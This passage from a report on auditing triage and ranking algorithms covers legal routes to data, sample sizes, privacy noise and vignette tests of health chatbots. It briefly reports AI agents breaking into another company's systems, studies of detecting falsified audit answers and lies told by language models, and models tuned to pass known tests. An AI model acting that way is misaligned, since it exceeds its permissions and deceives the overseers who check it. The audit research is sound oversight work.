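Researchers can also go to court, as Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit organisation in Berlin, did twice. Its first case was against X, which had refused to provide data for a study of elections in Germany. heise online's *Data access for researchers* reports that the Berlin Regional Court issued an injunction against X and then lifted it after a hearing. The judges accepted that DRI could demand data under the Act, but found that the case was not urgent enough for an injunction because DRI had waited too long. German courts typically expect applicants to act within a month or two.

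For its next project, on the 2026 Hungarian election, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. This time the regional court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher court ordered X to provide its public data, without limits on quantity, until 30 June. The court classed the refusal as a tort (a civil wrong), so DRI could sue in Germany and avoid the high cost of litigation in Ireland. It also rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was too political to qualify.

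Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, call this the first judicially recognised right of its kind anywhere, as far as they know. They work for DRI and the legal group that supported it, so they have an interest in a broad reading of the ruling, but they acknowledge that other German courts need not follow it. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, adds that the EU's own courts have not yet decided whether individuals can enforce the Act. For now, the main lesson from the two cases is that a researcher who expects a refusal should set a deadline in the first letter and have a lawyer ready when it passes.

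### Fake accounts and scraping in the United States

American auditors have long worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access". Most platforms ban fake accounts in their terms of service. If breaking those terms counts as exceeding authorized access, running a sock puppet could be a federal crime.

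Christian Sandvig, whose five audit designs are described above, challenged the Act with other researchers. Two of them planned to create fictitious employers and job seekers on recruitment sites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. It then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

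In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

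In May 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people merely for breaking terms of service, and gave fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites as an example of such a breach. The policy gives researchers some further reassurance, but the department can change it without asking Congress.

Platforms can still sue over scraping. LinkedIn spent years in court with hiQ, a company that scraped its members' public profiles. In April 2022, an appeals court held that scraping public pages probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year, a district court found that hiQ had nonetheless breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. Auditors usually accept a platform's terms when they create an account, so their legal risk is lower if they can see the ranking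 without logging in. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not ban logged-out scraping of public data.

X has also sued its critics. In 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over reports on hate speech, claiming that the group had scraped data in breach of X's terms. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. Even a failed lawsuit can be expensive and time-consuming for a small organisation to defend.

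A platform may be able to stop outside research without suing. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers through a browser extension. Zaccour and colleagues cite another case, in which the German group AlgorithmWatch ended an investigation of Instagram under pressure from the company.

### Why these rights do not reach triage

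The access rights in Article 40 apply only to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Peers notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine in August 2026, so someone who asks ChatGPT whether chest pain is an emergency is using a service that the Act covers. The Act doesn't cover the hospital's triage model or the French benefit score, because they don't publish users' content or search the web.

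The American rulings do not help much either, because they protect people who look at public websites, and a hospital or police force keeps its queue behind a login. An auditor who got past that login without permission would be doing what the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act most clearly forbids.

Zaccour and colleagues observe that new audit laws typically target platforms and leave out the algorithms used in public services. Data protection authorities may have the power to audit those algorithms, but they often lack the resources and tend to investigate in other ways. Access then depends largely on what the audited body chooses to offer. That body may benefit from releasing poor data, because it can claim to be transparent without revealing any disparity.

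Anyone else who wants to audit a triage ranking has to combine several weaker rights. The times in this table are for a first answer, and disputes take much longer.

| Route | Who may use it | What it can yield | Time | Common grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of information | Usually anyone | Manuals, contracts, test reports, totals, sometimes code | 20 working days in the UK and for US federal agencies; a month in France | Trade secrets, privacy, law enforcement, security, cost |
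| Access to one's own data (EU) | The person concerned | Inputs, score and, for automated decisions, an explanation | One month, or three if the request is complex | Other people's rights, trade secrets, crime prevention, security |
| Court disclosure | Parties to a lawsuit | Potentially the model, its data and testimony from staff | Months or years | Irrelevance, excessive burden, trade secrets, state secrecy |
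| Public registers | Anyone | Purpose, supplier and a general description | Immediate | Exemptions for security and policing |
| High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act | Mainly regulators | Documentation, logs and test results | Mostly from December 2027 | Confidentiality, security |

### Freedom of information

Freedom-of-information laws cover public bodies, so they apply to a British NHS hospital but not a private American one. In the United States, federal law covers federal agencies, and each state has its own law for its police forces and public hospitals. If a company supplies the model, the public body may not hold the code. It is more likely to hold the contract, the user manual and the results of any tests it ran before buying.

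These laws generally require a body to release records it already has, but do not require it to carry out new analysis. A request for "the error rate by ethnic group" will therefore fail if nobody has calculated it. Requests for existing validation reports, fairness assessments and monthly counts of cases in each score band are more likely to succeed.

Britain's welfare department gave Ben Spencer MP none of the rates he asked for in 2026, but in 2024 it had released something more useful, its internal fairness analysis of a model that chose which claims for advance payments to investigate. Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom-of-information request. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in the model's selections. But the department withheld details such as which age groups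 and nationalities were affected, saying that fraudsters could use them.

Police forces and benefit agencies often argue that people could game a ranking if they knew how it worked. This is reasonable for inputs that people can easily change. If French households knew that a recent email to the benefit agency lowered their score, some would send more emails. The argument is much less convincing for error rates by age or nationality, because people cannot change these to avoid a check. An auditor can sometimes avoid the objection by asking for a version no longer in use, like the older Caf models whose code French campaigners obtained.

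Objections based on trade secrets and security can delay a request well past the statutory deadline. In 2018 the Spanish foundation Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, a government program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The government refused, citing intellectual property, and two courts sided with it, partly out of concern for security. Spain's Supreme Court overruled them in September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio access. BOSCO applies fixed rules and does not rank anyone, but the ruling should help people who request the code of other public software in Spain. A statistical model, however, would probably have changed several times during the seven years the case took.

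Privacy is a more serious obstacle to getting individual cases. Patients and claimants did not agree to have their records published, and removing their names may not prevent others from recognising them. Public bodies therefore tend to release totals or heavily edited records, which can make estimates of bias unreliable.

### The rights of the person ranked

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU can ask any organisation for the data it holds about them. A triage score about an identifiable person is personal data, so patients and claimants can request their own scores. If a decision is automated, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

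The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The court ruled that the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had used her data to reach that result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. The company might satisfy the requirement by telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

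Such an explanation is similar to a paired test on one person. If a benefit office told a claimant that her score would have been 0.48 instead of 0.63 had she not recently moved house, she would know that the move had put her above a cutoff of 0.6. But she would be relying on the office's own calculation, and one explanation cannot show whether the model treats a group unfairly.

The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides what to disclose. The person may still receive only part of the information. Member states cannot write a general exemption for trade secrets into the right of access, like the one in Austrian law.

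The right to an explanation is tied to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which is the biggest difficulty for triage. Hospitals and benefit offices usually reply that a nurse or inspector makes the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. Evidence that staff almost never override a ranking would therefore help a claimant as well as an auditor.

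A ranking can also affect people without anyone formally refusing them anything. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that showing someone particular content through a recommender system might count as a decision, especially if the consequences can be serious. If choosing what appears in a social media feed can count as a decision, there is a good argument that assigning a place in the queue for urgent care does too. However, the board was writing only about online platforms, and a claimant would still have to show that the ranking was automated.

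Police use of personal data falls under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets member states restrict people's access to their data to protect investigations or public security. In those cases a person can ask the data protection authority to check the data on their behalf, but might learn only that the check was done.

An auditor can recruit many people to request their own data and then pool the answers, as Zannettou and colleagues did with TikTok users. For a triage ranking, this would produce a set of inputs and scores, enough to see roughly which facts raise a score. The pooled data would not show each person's place in the queue, and it would leave out people who do not know they have been scored.

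### Disclosure in court

A lawsuit can reveal more about a system than any other route, because judges can order the audited body to hand over documents and its staff to testify. But usually only someone affected by the ranking can sue. Courts also often restrict confidential material to the parties and their experts, so an auditor who serves as an expert witness may find a fault and be unable to publish it.

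In Idaho, disabled people sued after the state used a formula to cut their care budgets. According to Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, the state at first called the formula a trade secret and disclosed it only after the claimants went to court. The formula's developers turned out to have discarded about two-thirds of the historical records because of errors. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated the claimants' right to due process.

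Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin that year. He argued that his sentence was unfair because the judge had seen a COMPAS score and the developer would not reveal how the score weighted its inputs. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence. It said judges could consider COMPAS as long as they received written warnings about its limits, including that its workings were secret.

Courts sometimes count secrecy against the audited body. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to select people to investigate for possible benefit fraud, and would not disclose its risk model when civil rights groups sued. The groups did not prove that SyRI discriminated, but in February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it as a violation of the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

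The Court of Appeal in England took a similar approach to facial recognition in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020). It found it understandable that the supplier had kept its training data confidential, but held that the force still had a legal duty to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and had not done so. Auditors who never see the model can still use this ruling by asking a British public body what it did to check for bias. If the body replies that the supplier would not say, it is admitting that it may have broken the law.

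### Public registers and the AI Act

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. The Netherlands has had a national register since 2022, and British government departments must publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Local police forces and hospital trusts in Britain can choose whether to do the same. Auditors can use these entries to find out that a ranking exists and what to ask for next. The entries are poor evidence of how well the ranking works, because they are short and the audited body writes them.

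The EU's AI Act will add a Europe-wide database. The Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that triage emergency patients, prioritise emergency calls, assess eligibility for public benefits, or help the police assess the risk that someone will offend. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model like Caf's, which only selects households for checks. Tools that sort cybersecurity alerts will mostly not count as high-risk, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

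The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to document how they tested them, and public bodies to assess the effect on people's rights before using them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act generally covers older systems only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A hospital that installs a triage model in 2026 could therefore use it for almost four years before the duties apply.

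The EU's AI Act will not give researchers a right to data like that in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. People affected by a decision will be able to ask what role the AI system played in it, even if the decision was not fully automated. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a regulator. Equality bodies and ombudsmen designated by a member state can demand the system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask for a technical test. Researchers who have found signs of bias might do best to take them to one of these bodies. The Act's database of high-risk AI systems will be public except for the entries on policing, migration and border control, which only the authorities can read.

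### False reports to live services

Auditors test job sites with invented CVs, but testing a police force with invented burglaries would be far riskier legally. Fraud laws usually require an intention to gain something or cause a loss, and an auditor may be able to show that they intended neither. Laws against false reports mainly address the response that a report sets off, so good intentions are a much weaker defence.

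In England, anyone who wastes police time by knowingly making a false report of a crime can go to prison for up to six months. In France, falsely reporting an emergency in a way that could send out rescuers needlessly carries up to two years in prison and a fine of €30,000. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something that matters to its work can lead to five years in prison. An auditor's invented benefit claim could count as such a statement, even if the auditor withdrew it before the agency paid.

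There is good reason for laws against false reports. A fake CV wastes a few minutes of an employer's time, but a false report can keep a real one from being investigated. If 20 invented reports reached the top 100 in the office that can investigate 100 of its 1,000 reports, they would push out 20 real ones. Some of those would probably be urgent, so the audit would cause the same harm it was meant to detect. A false emergency call could also send an ambulance away from someone who needs it.

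An auditor who wants to submit invented cases should get written permission from the audited body and use a test copy of the system separate from the live queue. The permission should name the people involved, the dates and the kinds of case they will submit, and should allow them to publish the results. If the body refuses, the auditor has to use other methods, without submitting anything to a live service.

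## Choosing a method for the access and data available

Platform audits depend on five conditions: the auditor can create inputs, such as accounts or search queries; the auditor can see the output; repeating a test costs little; testing harms nobody; and a test case does not take the place of a real one. TikTok and X more or less meet all five, regardless of their terms of service. Triage systems rarely meet all five, so an auditor has to work out which conditions fail before choosing a method.

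### Which conditions fail

An outsider can seldom create a convincing input. A hospital's model uses vital signs that a nurse has measured, and an earlier version of the French benefit score depended on when a household had last emailed the agency. Chatbots that advise the public on symptoms are an exception because anyone can type in symptoms, so an auditor can test them much as they would test a search engine.

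Outsiders often cannot see the output either. A patient who waits three hours does not learn whether the model, the nurse or a shortage of beds caused the delay. A household that no inspector visits may not even know it has a score.

Tests are easy to repeat on X, where Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts. A hospital that agrees to run invented cases through a test copy of its system will probably limit how many, because its staff have to prepare the copy and supervise the work. In a live emergency department, nobody can send the same patient through twice under the same conditions.

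The last two conditions fail because triage allocates a scarce resource. An auditor's search query doesn't make anyone else wait, but a fake burglary report can displace a real one. Most methods that work for triage avoid this problem by using a test copy of the system or records of past cases, neither of which affects how long anyone waits.

### What each kind of access can prove

The table below matches the access and data an auditor has to a method and the strongest claim that method supports. A vignette is a written, invented case that the auditor submits to see how the system ranks it. A stand-in model is a copy of the system that the auditor builds from documents or data and tests instead of the original.

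| What the auditor has | Method | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public traces | Compare documents, official answers and complaints | A ranking exists, and the audited body did or did not make a check that the law requires |
| Totals for each group | Calculate and compare rates | The rates differed by about this much in this period |
| Records that people requested about themselves | Pool the records | Among those who asked, these facts went with higher scores |
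| Case records without scores | Build a stand-in model | A similar model would probably treat the groups differently |
| Case records with scores and outcomes | Compare the past ranking with what happened | The ranking missed this share of each group's urgent cases, as far as anyone knows the outcomes |
| Query access that shows only decisions or levels | Submit vignettes in pairs | Changing this attribute alone moved these cases across a threshold |
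| Query access that shows scores | Submit vignettes in pairs | Changing this attribute alone moved the scores by this much |
| The model's code and weights | Read the code and run the model | The model produces the difference in this way |

Query access and past records are useful for different questions. With query access, an auditor can run a paired test to show what caused a difference. Past records can show how many urgent cases the ranking missed, but the people in them differ in many ways, so a gap between groups may have several causes. An auditor with both can combine them. For example, Zaccour and colleagues cite a 2016 audit by Lum and Isaac of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, which ran police records through the model and compared the results by race.

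The legal route often determines what data the auditor gets. ProPublica obtained its COMPAS data through a public records request, while Koulish and Evans used court orders to get individual records from a risk tool used by American immigration authorities. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only totals for each group when it investigated the tax authority's fraud model for childcare benefits in 2021. Zaccour and colleagues note that the institute's analysis still served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

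People's rights to their own data can help when the organization being audited refuses to cooperate. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) audited Uber's pay and pricing without the company's consent, relying on requests for personal data. Besides the general right of access, the GDPR entitles people to some of their data in a machine-readable form, so the auditor doesn't have to retype it from hundreds of letters.

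Code can be less complete than it looks. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the available part of the codebase, without access to the company's engineers or undisclosed settings, and listed its dead ends. Auditors who receive part of a triage system's code should publish a similar list, so that readers do not mistake an unexamined component for a sound one.

An auditor who sees only decisions can miss effects that scores would reveal. Suppose that a benefit office checks households with scores above 0.6, and that changing a claimant's nationality raises a score from 0.45 to 0.55. An auditor who sees only whether the office would check the household will record no effect, despite the large change in the score. The same increase would trigger a check on a household that started at 0.55.

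Audit reports should state exactly which outputs the auditor saw, because the usual labels for access are ambiguous. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses "black-box" for decisions alone, "gray-box" for scores and "white-box" for logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. But *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reserves "white-box" for full access to the model, including its weights. An auditor who reports white-box access could therefore have seen only the logits or the whole model.

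### How many cases an auditor needs

The right kind of data can still mislead if there is too little of it. Zaccour and colleagues studied this with two models. One predicted whether people released on parole in the state of Georgia would reoffend within three years, based on about 25,800 records. The other used about 222,000 survey responses to predict which low-income people in New York had public health insurance. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the data and used the rest to measure the gap between racial groups, repeating this over 100 random splits. Then they deliberately damaged the audit data in different ways and checked whether an auditor would still reach the right conclusion.

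In one case the true gap was −0.07, meaning the model labelled Black parolees as future reoffenders 7 percentage points more often than white parolees. The gap had the opposite sign in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in 25% of samples of 500. An auditor using one of those samples would have reported that the model slightly disadvantaged white people.

These error rates are higher than one would expect from sampling alone. The standard error of the difference between two groups' rates is

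SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

where p is the rate in each group and n is the number of people in it. Judging by its precision and recall, the parole model flagged about 70% of people. For a sample of 1,000, that gives a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap should have the wrong sign in about 1% of samples, or 5% with samples of 500. The simulation also retrained the model for each split and resampled the audit data, and both add variation. An auditor who tests one fixed model probably faces a lower risk than the simulation suggests, but should calculate it before starting.

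If the auditor wants to compare recall, the sample size n is the number of urgent reports in each group, which is usually far smaller than the total number of reports. In the office with 1,000 reports, recall was 80% for group A, which had 35 urgent reports, and 47% for group B, which had 15. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about 5 to 62 percentage points. To estimate the gap to within 10 points, an auditor would need about 160 urgent reports from each group. If 5% of reports are urgent, that means about 3,200 reports from each group.

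Zaccour and colleagues estimate that an audit needs at least several hundred people in each group, even with perfect data. They tested only models that give yes/no answers and suspect that auditing risk scores takes more and better data.

### What privacy protection does to the data

To avoid exposing individuals, an audited body can add random noise to its totals before releasing them. This is a form of differential privacy, and a number called epsilon (ε) controls the amount of noise. In the method Zaccour and colleagues used, the average size of the noise in each count is 1/ε, so a count is off by about 2 if ε is 0.5, 20 if it is 0.05 and 100 if it is 0.01.

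The noise does not grow with the size of the table, so it barely affects results from large tables. With more than 5,000 people, an auditor could still tell which group was worse off when ε was as low as 0.05, but with 1,000 people ε had to be about 0.5 or higher. Estimates of the gap's size were less reliable, and in small samples they often fell outside the range that the full data gave.

A triage table can contain very small counts even when the total caseload is large. Group B had only eight missed urgent reports, and noise averaging 20 would make that figure meaningless. An auditor should therefore ask for the value of ε and for full-year totals, because adding noise to one yearly table distorts the counts less than adding it to twelve monthly ones.

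Removing fields from individual records can do more harm. The researchers could delete a few minor fields with little effect, but deleting a single important one could mislead an auditor, usually by making a large gap look smaller. This problem arises when auditors run incomplete records through the model themselves. Deleting fields afterwards cannot change the scores the system originally gave, so those scores are worth requesting from the audited body even when auditors can query the model.

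Incomplete records are also a problem if one group's records have more blanks than the other's. Deleting 1% of the values in the five most important fields, for the disadvantaged group only, put 28% of the estimates outside the range from complete data. Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones) performed worst. With one generator, PrivBayes, the groups appeared to be treated equally however large the true gap was.

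### More queries or a look inside

An auditor who negotiates with the audited body may have to choose between more queries and access to the model's internals. The experiment by Goyal and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much each helps. Their auditing programs estimated the gap between two groups from 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, if the program was large enough to use them. A larger program reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

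The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can calculate it without knowing how the model produced them.

Detecting falsified answers is much harder from outputs alone. When the developer swapped in the response to a different input, Goyal and colleagues chose an input that flipped the prediction but left the model's confidence about the same. They measured detection by AUC, which here is the probability that the auditing program scores a random falsified answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

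With only yes/no outputs, the program's AUC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average. Access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The average AUC with all of this access was about 0.69, so even an auditor with full access could easily miss a careful cheat.

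Falsified answers were easier to detect when the researchers didn't require them to match the model's confidence. The program could then detect them almost perfectly from the raw scores, because their scores were unusually close to the threshold. This is another reason for auditors of triage systems to insist on scores.

Goyal and colleagues also trained programs to detect lies told by four large language models, which is relevant to triage systems that explain their recommendations in words. Access to one internal layer of the model helped most. With that layer and 100 conversations, the average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 conversations without it. But even with the most data and full access, the programs scored only 0.67 on types of lie they had not been trained on, compared with 0.99 on the type they had.

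Access agreements can also limit an auditor's time, the questions they can examine and what they can publish. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. An auditor negotiating with a hospital should pay as much attention to such terms as to the code.

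### Choosing queries one batch at a time

If an audited body allows only a few hundred queries, the auditor can save some by choosing each batch in light of the earlier answers. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method for this called BAFA, short for Bounded Active Fairness Auditing. The auditor needs a large pool of cases for which they know each person's group and the correct result, and then follows these steps:

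1. Submit a small sample that covers the different groups, and record the scores.
2. Train two small models to imitate the scores collected so far. Make one of them show the largest gap between groups that is compatible with those scores, and the other the smallest.
3. Treat these two gaps as the upper and lower limits of the estimate, and stop if they are close enough together.
4. Otherwise, submit the cases on which the two models disagree most, and go back to step 2.

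The method saves queries by skipping cases for which both models predict the same score, because submitting them is unlikely to narrow the range.

BAFA needed 144 queries on average to bring the error down to 0.02 on a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately made biased. Ordinary stratified sampling, which draws set numbers of cases from each group, needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies. BAFA needed 340 queries there, compared with 1,748 for stratified sampling, about five times as many, and it did worse than stratified sampling for the first 100 or so.

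The lower figure is probably a better guide for most audits, because the hate-speech detector was closely related to the small models that imitated it, and an outside auditor can rarely arrange that. BAFA also saves fewer queries when the auditor can accept a larger error. With a target error of 0.05, it needed 148 queries on GPT-4.1-mini, while stratified sampling needed 212. Retraining the two models after every batch also takes a lot of computing power, which Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge conflicts with their aim of helping small organisations.

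BAFA could suit an auditor who has thousands of past cases with known outcomes but only limited use of a test copy. However, the version Hartmann and colleagues tested measures the gap in AUC between groups, which has a serious weakness for triage. Each group's AUC is the chance that a random urgent case ranks above a random non-urgent case from the same group. If a ranking put everyone in group B below everyone in group A but ordered each group perfectly, both groups would have an AUC of 1 and the gap would be zero, even if nobody from group B ever reached the capacity cutoff. The gap in recall at a fixed threshold would be a better measure here. The researchers expect BAFA to work for that too, but they have not tested it.

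### Testing on the right population

Even many well-chosen queries will give the wrong answer if the test cases differ too much from the real ones. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues proved in *P2NIA* (2025) that the error can be as large as the statistical distance between the two populations.

Their proof uses an invented model that ignores group membership in ordinary cases but decides by group alone when a case has a certain feature. If no real case has that feature, the true gap between groups is zero, but if 10% of the auditor's test cases have it, the auditor will measure a gap of 10 percentage points. If instead 10% of real cases have the feature and none of the test cases do, the auditor will miss a real gap of 10 points.

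The researchers also trained a model on data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The true gap between men and women in its predictions was 0.01. When they tested it on people from another state, their estimate of the gap was off by about 0.13 on average. They treated 0.2 as the largest acceptable gap, so an auditor who used data from Nebraska, Utah or any of four other states would have wrongly failed the model.

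Auditors who write their own triage cases can easily misjudge the average gap between groups among real patients, because they tend to include more serious or unusual cases than a hospital sees. Suppose that a model treats two groups equally when they have sprains, but under-triages group B 10 percentage points more often than group A when they have chest pain. If half the test cases involve chest pain and the rest involve sprains, the average gap in the test will be 5 points, but if only 6% of real patients have chest pain, the true average is 0.6 points.

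An auditor can correct the average by weighting each type of case by its share of the real caseload, which a hospital may be willing to disclose even if it won't release individual records. Reporting the chest-pain result separately is also worthwhile, because a 10-point gap could be dangerous for those patients, however few they are.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose instead that the audited body run its own data through the model and give the auditor a privacy-protected version of the results, made either by randomly changing some entries or by generating synthetic records. In most of their tests, this gave more accurate estimates than querying the model with random profiles. Random profiles are a weak baseline, however, because they include many combinations that rarely occur in real life.

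This success with synthetic data seems to conflict with the warning from Zaccour and colleagues. The method probably worked because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set their generators to preserve the relationships between group, true outcome and prediction, which an auditor needs to calculate the gap. The same data might be misleading about anything the auditor had not requested in advance. The auditor also has to trust the audited body, which produces every record and could falsify the results.

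### Whether black-box access is enough

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should demand. Cen and Alur consider query access, which they call black-box access, the minimum. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights. Developers can produce many different models from the same data or design, so an auditor who sees only these cannot be sure how the finished system behaves. Querying tests the finished model directly, much as a crash test does a car. It also reveals fewer trade secrets, and the auditor can usually repeat the same tests after the developer changes the model.

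Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and may miss rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Query access also makes it hard to examine the parts of a system separately. They recommend full access to the model together with "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, data and internal test results.

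Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it seems. They accept that black-box access is not always enough, for example when an auditor wants to know what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But they think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, and they would extend access only where the purpose of the audit requires it. Goyal and colleagues' results support Cen and Alur on measuring a gap between groups, and Casper and colleagues on detecting manipulation.

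For triage, Casper and colleagues' strongest argument is the one for access to documents. Without documents, an auditor may not know what the score predicts, where the cutoff lies or what staff do with the result, and so could misread the 7% fraud rate in the French checks. Many of the techniques that Casper and colleagues recommend for full access are designed for large neural networks and would add little to an audit of a simple score based on a few dozen facts about a household.

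Whatever the access, the auditor also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. For a gap between two groups, the auditor chooses a tolerance, η, and calculates

g = |rate for group A − rate for group B| − η

The system complies if g is zero or less. The auditor can only estimate g, so the result depends on which side has to prove its case. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, they need strong evidence to show otherwise, so the audited body benefits from releasing little data. If they presume that it does not comply, the body has a reason to release more. New York City's rules on hiring software require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not specify which presumption applies. Cen and Alur point out that presuming compliance would give employers an incentive to release minimal data.

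Suppose the office with 1,000 reports must keep its recall gap within 10 percentage points. The estimated gap is 33 points, with an interval from 5 to 62. Because the interval includes gaps both below and above 10, an auditor could not overturn a presumption of either compliance or violation. Hartmann and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty and declaring a violation only if the whole interval is above the limit. Here, the auditor should publish the interval and ask the office for several more months of records.

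## Testing with invented cases

Past records may contain too few of the emergencies an auditor wants to examine, and they seldom include two people who differ in only one way. An auditor who can query the system can invent both kinds of case and submit them to a test copy or to a public product such as a health chatbot.

The auditor writes vignettes, asks experts how urgent each one is, and gives the AI system versions that differ by one factor. The auditor should run each version several times, because many AI systems give varying answers to the same input. The auditor then scores the answers against the experts' and repeats the test in another format to see whether the result depends on how the questions are worded.

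OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to advise the public. That February, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a widely covered paper in *Nature Medicine*, reported that the product under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The test was careful in many ways, but that figure is easy to misread.

### Writing the cases

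Ramaswamy and colleagues used 30 scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each came in two versions, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, while the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. Comparing the two showed how much the measurements helped. For patients who could safely stay at home, 66% of ChatGPT Health's responses were right with measurements and only 5% without them.

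Removing information can also change the right answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They point out that the versions without measurements kept the same urgency label. People with type 1 diabetes usually have a glucose meter, so a vignette about one with worrying symptoms but no reading describes an unusual patient. An auditor who removes a fact should ask the experts to rate the new version from scratch.

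Language models can write vignettes faster than doctors can. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 112 vignettes. They chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, such as depression and self-neglect, and had the model describe each at four levels of urgency, so the test had as many emergencies as routine cases. A psychiatrist checked all the vignettes.

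Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each vignette into a message from a patient or relative. To check whether Claude's writing style affected the results, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write the messages instead. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

### Agreeing on the right urgency

Experts should rate each vignette independently and without seeing the system's answer. Fleiss' kappa measures how much they agree beyond chance:

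κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of pairs of raters who chose the same level, and P_e is the share expected by chance. In the psychiatric test, 50 clinicians rated the vignettes, with five to eight ratings per vignette. Pairs of clinicians agreed 63% of the time, compared with roughly 26% by chance, so κ was 0.50. If professionals disagree this much, some of a chatbot's "errors" may be reasonable judgments.

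The three doctors who rated the ChatGPT Health vignettes agreed closely (κ = 0.90). But they worked from the same guidelines and had all co-written the study, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what other doctors would decide than agreement among outside raters would have been.

They used four levels: A, monitor at home; B, see a doctor in the next few weeks; C, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours; and D, go to the emergency department now. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. This is fair to the system when the guidelines leave room for judgment, but it makes the test easier. ChatGPT Health was right 99.5% of the time on the 24 vignettes where both C and D counted as correct. Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as the single right answer.

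### What the 52% counts

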